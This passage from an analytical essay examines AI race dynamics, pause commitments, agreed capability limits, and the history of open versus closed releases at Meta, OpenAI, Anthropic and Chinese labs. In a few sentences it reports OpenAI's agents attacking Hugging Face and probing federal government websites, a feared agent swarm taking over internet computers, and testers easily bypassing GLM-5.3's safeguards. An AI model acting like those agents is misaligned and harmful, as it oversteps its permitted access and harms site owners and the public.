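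Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. The company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic envisages a delay if it is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

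This policy puts Bostrom's claim into practice, since Anthropic would pause only if it were far enough ahead of its rivals. The companies may have wanted looser rules anyway and cited competition as an acceptable reason. Either way, their promises to stop now depend partly on what rivals do.

Neither company's clause singles out open-weight rivals, but an open release could keep OpenAI's in effect for longer. If a closed rival launches a dangerous model, it can add safeguards the following week, and OpenAI could then no longer invoke the clause. But nobody can add safeguards to every copy of a downloaded model. GLM-5.3 looks like the sort of release OpenAI's clause describes. It is nearly as good at hacking as leading closed models from the spring of 2026, and testers easily bypassed its safeguards.

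### OpenAI's two pauses

Close competition does not always prevent a developer from pausing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI halted development twice in three months. It paused in July 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and again in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. The company said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

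OpenAI is still one of the leading developers after both pauses, so having close rivals doesn't always prevent a leader from stopping. Bostrom wrote only that stopping *could* be impossible without giving up the lead, and his example was a six-month pause. Both of OpenAI's pauses fitted within a single summer and autumn, and both followed public embarrassments, when carrying on would also have harmed the company. They therefore don't show that a company would stop for half a year to finish safety work that nobody outside had asked for.

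Some of the people building AI systems want to restore the option to pause. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter, quoted by Reece (2026), saying that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

### Pressure from open weights and from closed rivals

Open-weight developers put pressure on a leader partly by being close behind. Moonshot would be about as close if it kept its weights private, and that would not reassure a government afraid of Chinese AI. Anthropic made this distinction in July 2026, when it said that distillation could bring China within a few months of the American frontier and that it mattered far less whether the resulting models had open weights. Amodei also separates the two dangers. According to The Decoder, one of his "nightmare scenarios" is an authoritarian state with stronger models than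 America's, which could happen without anyone publishing weights, and the other is the misuse of powerful open models.

Publishing weights adds to the race in two ways. Other companies can start from a strong model instead of training one, as American developers now often do with Chinese models, so more groups get close to the frontier. Open models also take business from closed ones, which gives closed developers a reason to release their next model sooner. But a company that relies on downloaded models still needs its own compute and research to overtake the leader.

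The timing of the calls to slow down also suggests that leaders worry more about things other than open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley in July by approaching the performance of American models. Google and OpenAI then joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies in a letter asking Washington not to restrict open weights. Companies that thought open models were forcing them to be reckless would be unlikely to sign it, although signing was also good publicity.

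In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet's computers on a huge scale. Both reasons concerned closed models. The closed laboratories were already racing each other, and would continue even if every open-weight developer stopped.

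### Agreed limits on capability

If no company can stop for long on its own, several might stop together. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

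Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that a company racing to stay in front also leads others to race, however good an example it sets. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made the proposal. Rules that slow everyone would tend to preserve the current order, so rivals have reason to be suspicious when the leader suggests them.

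OpenAI made its own proposal in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

where e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its AI's behaviour well enough.

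On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned this into two principles. There should be evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their view that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this amounted to having no limits. The objection is fair until someone specifies a numerical limit and who can enforce it.

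In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing its figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he saw problems with basing a limit on perplexity. It describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought developers could easily game it, and that a limit would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

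### What open-weight models mean for such limits

Open weights make Kaplan's objection stronger. If a company publishes a raw model that stays within the limit, anyone with enough compute can make it much more capable with more reinforcement learning. Developers who catch up with less compute might also stay under a limit that constrains the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for instance, nearly matched GPT-5 with far less training compute. If it did so partly through distillation and better reinforcement learning, its perplexity was probably worse than its abilities would suggest.

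An open-weight developer that does not sign could also pass the signatories while they wait. With a lag of three months, it would reach their level in three months if it kept up its usual pace. It probably couldn't, because it would no longer have stronger models to distill or somebody else's successes to follow. If its progress fell to a fraction *f* of the usual rate, catching up would take

3/*f* months

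If outsiders moved at half speed, the signatories could wait six months, which is just enough for Bostrom's example. For the one or two years Amodei wants, outsiders would have to slow to between a quarter and an eighth of their usual pace. Nobody can say whether that is realistic, because nobody knows how much followers depend on leaders. Anthropic believes China can't build stronger models than America's without American chips. If so, export controls could keep Chinese followers behind for longer, but they wouldn't slow an American company that refused to sign.

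Followers cause a problem even if they never overtake the leaders. The limits are supposed to hold until developers can monitor what their AI does, but a developer can't monitor a model that strangers run on their own machines. A capability level that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be too high for an open one. An agreement would need a lower limit for releasing weights than for training, or a required wait between the two.

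Compliance is easier to check with open models. If a developer publishes the raw weights, anyone can measure the model's perplexity on the same text. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the company or the evaluators it lets in. An agreed limit would also serve Zuckerberg's aim of spreading power, at least for a while, because open models would keep improving while the best closed ones did not. That gives defenders of open models a good reason to support a limit, and the leading companies a reason to hesitate.

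### A month's delay, or a reason not to race

Zuckerberg took the opposite position in August, writing that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. But he also acknowledged that American laboratories might sometimes extend their lead by more than a few months, and that taking more time to reduce new risks might then lead to safer solutions. So he and Bostrom agree that a lead can give developers time to improve safety, but they disagree over whether to protect that time or treat it as too short to use.

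Delaying a release also differs from pausing development. A company can keep training its next model while the government examines the last one, so it loses a month of sales rather than a month of progress. That loss is still serious if customers always want the newest model, but it isn't the same as letting China develop better AI, and a one-month delay would not erase a three-month lead over Chinese open models.

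President Trump has drawn a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. In September he said that America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. But a large lead would let America slow down without losing it, as Mowshowitz argued in December when he wrote that America had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Bostrom suggested another way to reduce the risk, which relies on openness instead of a lead. Developers could commit to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, so that losing the race would matter less. The model treats this as lower enmity. With five teams who know each other's capabilities and *µ* at 2, halving enmity reduces the risk from 67% to 45%, more than removing two of the teams would.

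Giving away weights has not had that effect so far. Americans can download the best Chinese models for free, yet their government still restricts China's access to chips. This is understandable, because governments fear the systems their rivals haven't released yet. Trump and Xi Jinping did agree in September to share information about AI dangers, according to Condon, but a string of accidents is a more likely cause than open weights.

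Bostrom also proposed that competitors own shares in one another, start joint research ventures or pledge to develop advanced AI only for the common good. Google owns part of Anthropic and would gain something if Anthropic won, but the two still compete hard. Google's stake gives it far less than a full share in the benefits. A promise to share all the benefits could do much more to reduce the pressure to race, but only if rivals believed it while there was still time to slow down.

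## Whether a promise of openness can be kept

Rivals have less reason to believe a promise to share if the developer can withdraw it. Bostrom's objection to open science and code applied mainly to the final stage before advanced AI, so a laboratory could publish freely in the early years, when openness has the fewest drawbacks, and stop when that stage begins.

Bostrom noticed that this plan undermines one of the main reasons to want openness, which is the hope that nobody will monopolise advanced AI. A laboratory that can close at the critical moment offers no protection against a monopoly. He concluded that reversible openness isn't a credible commitment to share.

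The race model illustrates how much the effect of a promise depends on whether the teams believe it. In the model, lowering the enmity between five teams from 1 to 0.5 cut the risk of disaster from 67% to 45%. Suppose a promise to share would have that effect if everyone believed it. If the teams think there is only a one-in-five chance that the winner will keep the promise, they act on an average enmity of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, and the risk falls only to 64%.

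Nobody can recall a published model, but a company can stop publishing new ones, and the old ones fall behind quickly. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If every developer stopped publishing today, the best closed models a year from now could, on those estimates, handle tasks about eight times as long as the best open ones could (2^((12 + 4.4)/5.5)). So past releases give people something to fall back on, but they only limit a monopoly for a while.

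### What companies gain by giving models away

Bostrom expected some openness even from selfish companies. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory can recruit better people, especially young researchers who are not yet well known. Openness also lets managers compare their own work with outside standards. Copying an idea takes time, so a company that publishes one still gets a head start. A company may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea is free, as a mining company does if it invents a better way to extract ore it already owns.

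Zuckerberg's case for Llama includes most of these reasons. He wrote in the 2024 letter that Meta did not sell access to AI models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. The asset Meta stood to gain from was its apps, which billions of people used. He also expected outsiders to make Llama cheaper to run, as had happened with Meta's servers after it published the designs and suppliers standardised on them. In February 2024 he told investors that openness helped Meta to recruit, and that its data and products would still set it apart.

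These were good reasons for Meta to be open in 2024, but each could stop applying. Meta might start selling access to models, or find that it could recruit researchers better with money than with openness. In the summer of 2025 it reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million. Three months before the letter, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would hold back a model if a change in its capabilities made release irresponsible.

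### OpenAI's retreat

From the beginning, OpenAI left itself room to become less open. In its certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, it promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Only a few weeks later, in his email about becoming less open, Sutskever argued that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still favoured sharing everything for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

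The founders had thus privately agreed to be open early and closed later, the plan that Bostrom would soon describe. OpenAI published the email only in March 2024, during its legal dispute with Musk. Until then, people who took the founding statement as a commitment could not have known that OpenAI's leaders didn't see it as one.

OpenAI did warn publicly, in its 2018 charter, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but it mentioned no commercial reason. Its handling of GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fits that account well. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It published larger and larger versions over the following months and released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already published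 a replica. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it had little commercial reason to wait.

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through a paid service. It said on its website that selling access would help pay for research and that few organisations apart from large companies could run such a big model themselves. Its only safety reason was that a service would let it cut off people who misused the model.

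OpenAI became more secretive in March 2023, when it withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its technical report on GPT-4, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. That week Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become the more important one. He also said the company had been wrong to be so open in its early years.

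OpenAI partly reversed course after DeepSeek released R1. In January 2025 Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, and that not all his colleagues agreed. In August the company released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after delaying them for further safety tests. The larger one performed about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini. Two days later OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 and kept it closed. Its current leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is closed too.

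Old models help separate safety reasons for secrecy from commercial ones. A safety case for secrecy weakens once someone else has published an equally capable model, because one more release then adds little risk. A wish to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits over training data can last much longer. Open models had clearly overtaken GPT-3 by 2023, yet OpenAI did not then publish GPT-3's weights, so the model's danger can't have been the reason. OpenAI may have had little to gain by publishing an obsolete model, but that is also a commercial reason.

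### Meta opens up, then closes

Meta at first moved in the opposite direction, loosening its terms as its models got closer to the frontier. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but somebody leaked the weights. That July it released Llama 2 for commercial use as well, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed special permission, and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a rival language model. A year later, with Llama 3.1, Meta allowed developers to use outputs this way if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

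The change came in July 2025, after the disappointing reception of Llama 4. In a statement on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On an earnings call the same day, he denied that his thinking had changed much, saying that Meta had never published everything. He also gave investors a commercial reason for caution. Some models were becoming too big for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help Meta's competitors.

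On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory under Alexandr Wang, and kept it closed. Kahn called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar spending on AI in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (2026). Zuckerberg promised on launch day that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

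Meta was still behind the leading models when it closed its own. *Life After Llama*, an article on the change of strategy, gives Muse Spark 52 points on a composite index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 with 57 each and Claude Opus 4.6 with 53. Meta admitted to weaknesses in coding and agentic tasks. It had released Llama 3.1 openly when that model was about as close to the frontier.

Meta's business had changed more than its rank. With the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, it began selling developers access to its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes the service as far cheaper than its closest rivals and notes that Meta can subsidise it from advertising. Zuckerberg presented the low price as an attack on other laboratories' "very high margins". Cheap access does spread AI, but in 2024 he had explained Meta's openness by saying that the company didn't sell access, and that explanation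 no longer holds.

### The return to open releases

On 10 August 2026, the day Zuckerberg's essay for Meta appeared, the company published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on people's own machines, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta promised to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 later. Fortune reported that Spark was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, so publishing its weights that week would have meant giving away the company's best product.

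Meta took about nine weeks to open Muse Spark 1.2, and by then it had better models. On 2 September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Three days before opening version 1.2, it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, available only through its own services.

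| Meta model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Not published at launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Published on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Published the same day |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Undecided at launch, still unpublished in late October |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |

Meta kept the literal terms of its promise, and it had a good reason for part of the delay because it gave the open version extra safety training. But people who welcomed the August announcement expecting Meta's best model received one that was two launches behind its latest.

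According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang has since said publicly that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two positions are compatible if "secret" means that outsiders can't use a model at all, because Meta's customers can use Muse Wonder. By that definition, though, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't keeping their best models secret either when they sell them.

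### What the licence allows

The two open Muse models came out on quite different terms. Muse Glimmer has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard one for open-source software, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model and which the licensor can't revoke as long as users comply with it. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, sets out the main conditions:

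- Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or to build it into their own software.
- A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once it has passed $20 million in gross revenue over twelve months.
- Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Nobody may use it for military purposes or in critical infrastructure.

Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a few giant companies. The new limit affects any hosting company of moderate size, and most people who want a model this large have to rent it from a host. Competition between hosts helps protect those renters, but under this licence Meta can decide which large hosts may offer the model and how much to charge them.

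This isn't entirely new, since Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama ought to share the revenue. It also gives Meta far less control than it has over Muse Wonder, because a university or a business can still download the weights and run them without asking. Meta's terms mainly bind large, law-abiding companies that it could sue, so the ban on military use has the same weakness as the one in Llama's terms, which did not stop the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT.

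Other developers set looser terms than Meta, which requires a company hosting Muse Spark Open to negotiate with it if the company grows large using the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the same licence with one added condition, that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

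### The board's new power

Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that it was in nobody's interest for him or anyone else to decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta is therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He encouraged other laboratories to do something similar.

This could prevent some bad decisions. Directors who must approve criteria in advance will find it harder to overlook a failed test later, and executives will have to explain themselves to people who don't report to them. But Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. OpenAI's board had stronger formal powers when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days.

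The board can find that a model is too dangerous to release, but nothing in Zuckerberg's description lets it make Meta release a model that is safe enough. Zuckerberg considers the greatest danger to be a laboratory keeping powerful models for itself. To prevent that, a board would need to know about models before anyone proposed releasing them and have the power to order access for outsiders.

### Open releases elsewhere

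Chinese companies have the best recent record of openness, and their motives look much like those Bostrom listed. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology is changing fast, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talent. He said DeepSeek would not go closed. Alibaba has a large cloud business, which becomes more valuable when customers rent its machines to run Qwen. Publishing weights also helps Chinese companies reach foreign customers who may not want to send their data to China, and it lets a company short of chips leave the hosting to others.

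Even so, Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, closed. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spent much of 2024 arguing that closed models were better. But weeks after R1 came out, Baidu announced that it would open its next Ernie models, and it did so in June 2025.

The French company Mistral became known in 2023 for its freely licensed models. In February 2024 it launched Mistral Large without releasing the weights. Mistral ranked the model second only to GPT-4 among those available through a paid interface. The company has since fallen further behind the leaders and returned to open releases for its largest models. Kitson describes the latest, Large 4, as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open weights.

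Anthropic has kept every Claude model closed. It never made a general promise of openness, so it hasn't broken one, but it also hasn't given people who worry about monopoly a commitment they could rely on.

### How the law treats open models

The European Union's AI Act has lighter rules for some open-source models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Open-source models are exempt from this, though their developers must still respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. As Constantin noted, frontier models tend to exceed this threshold.

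Kitson suggests that Meta opened Muse Spark partly to benefit from the exemption. If so, it probably chose the wrong licence. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission excluded licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, and Meta requires one from large hosts. The model may also be too big. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, so a model with 42 billion active weights reaches 10²⁵ after

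10²⁵ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 trillion tokens

Meta used about that many for one of its Llama 4 models, and reinforcement learning would add to the total. Muse Glimmer, which is smaller and has a standard licence, is much more likely to qualify. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 would also fall below the threshold, while GPT-5 would be well above it. The exemption therefore most helps developers of small models and followers who catch up with little compute, and it gives the leading companies no reason to open their best work.

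American policy has mostly not restricted open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, but the rule exempted any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May and two months later called for more open models. Such an exemption is hard to avoid, because export licences can't control access to a file that anyone can download.

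China is trying to act at an earlier stage. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reported that the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and would give open-source exports a simplified licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But the government could still refuse a licence for any model that the final rules cover, so Liang may be unable to promise that DeepSeek will stay open, even if he intends it to. If Beijing did stop the releases, the rest of the world would have to rely on weaker American open models.

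### Open until it matters, or open when behind

This record has two simple explanations. A developer may be "open until it matters", publishing its models while they are fairly harmless and stopping once they become dangerous, whether it is ahead of its competitors or behind. Or it may be "open when behind", publishing to win users from the leaders until it has something better to sell.

OpenAI's charter gives safety as a reason to publish less, and its handling of GPT-2 supports that. Most of the other evidence suggests that competition matters more. Mistral closed its best model when it thought it was near the top, then returned to open releases after falling behind. Baidu changed its mind about openness after a rival's open model embarrassed it, and Altman did too, to some extent. Z.ai briefly delayed GLM-5.3 to improve its safeguards but published it despite its skill at hacking, which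 is hard to explain if danger determines whether a model is released. Safety concerns often seem to affect when and how developers publish a model more than whether they do.

Meta doesn't quite fit either explanation, because Muse Spark was behind its rivals and Meta still closed it. By then Meta wanted to sell access, but that can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to models they also give away. The explanation that covers the most cases is that developers publish when they expect to gain more from wide use than from exclusive sales. Trailing developers are more often in that position, particularly if foreign customers distrust them or they lack the chips to serve everyone. Muse Spark Open fits this explanation too. In Meta's own tests, as reported by Riley, it trailed three Chinese open models on a coding benchmark, so customers who wanted to download a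 coding model already had better ones.

The evidence can't settle the question, because the most capable models are usually also the most dangerous and the most profitable. When a leader closes its best model, all the explanations predict the same thing. Some future cases would separate them:

- A trailing developer tests a model, finds it dangerous and withholds it for good, although publishing would win it customers. That would count in favour of "open until it matters".
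- A Chinese developer overtakes every closed model. If it publishes the weights anyway, being behind was not its reason for openness.
- A closed developer's old models stop being dangerous by comparison with what others have published. If safety was its reason for secrecy, it should be willing to release them.

The second case may arise soon if Chinese developers stay about three months behind, but the export rules could make the result harder to interpret by taking the decision away from the company.

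A developer that wanted rivals to believe its promise could bind itself before anyone knew who would win. It might deposit each model's weights with an independent trustee, under a contract to publish them after twelve months. Rivals and the public would then know roughly how long any monopoly could last. But a contract with no exceptions might one day force the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons, and nobody could undo it. An exception for dangerous models would solve this, but it would also let a developer keep its most valuable model by declaring it dangerous. If the company's chief executive, or directors the chief executive could replace, decided which models were dangerous, rivals would have little more reason to believe the promise than they have now.
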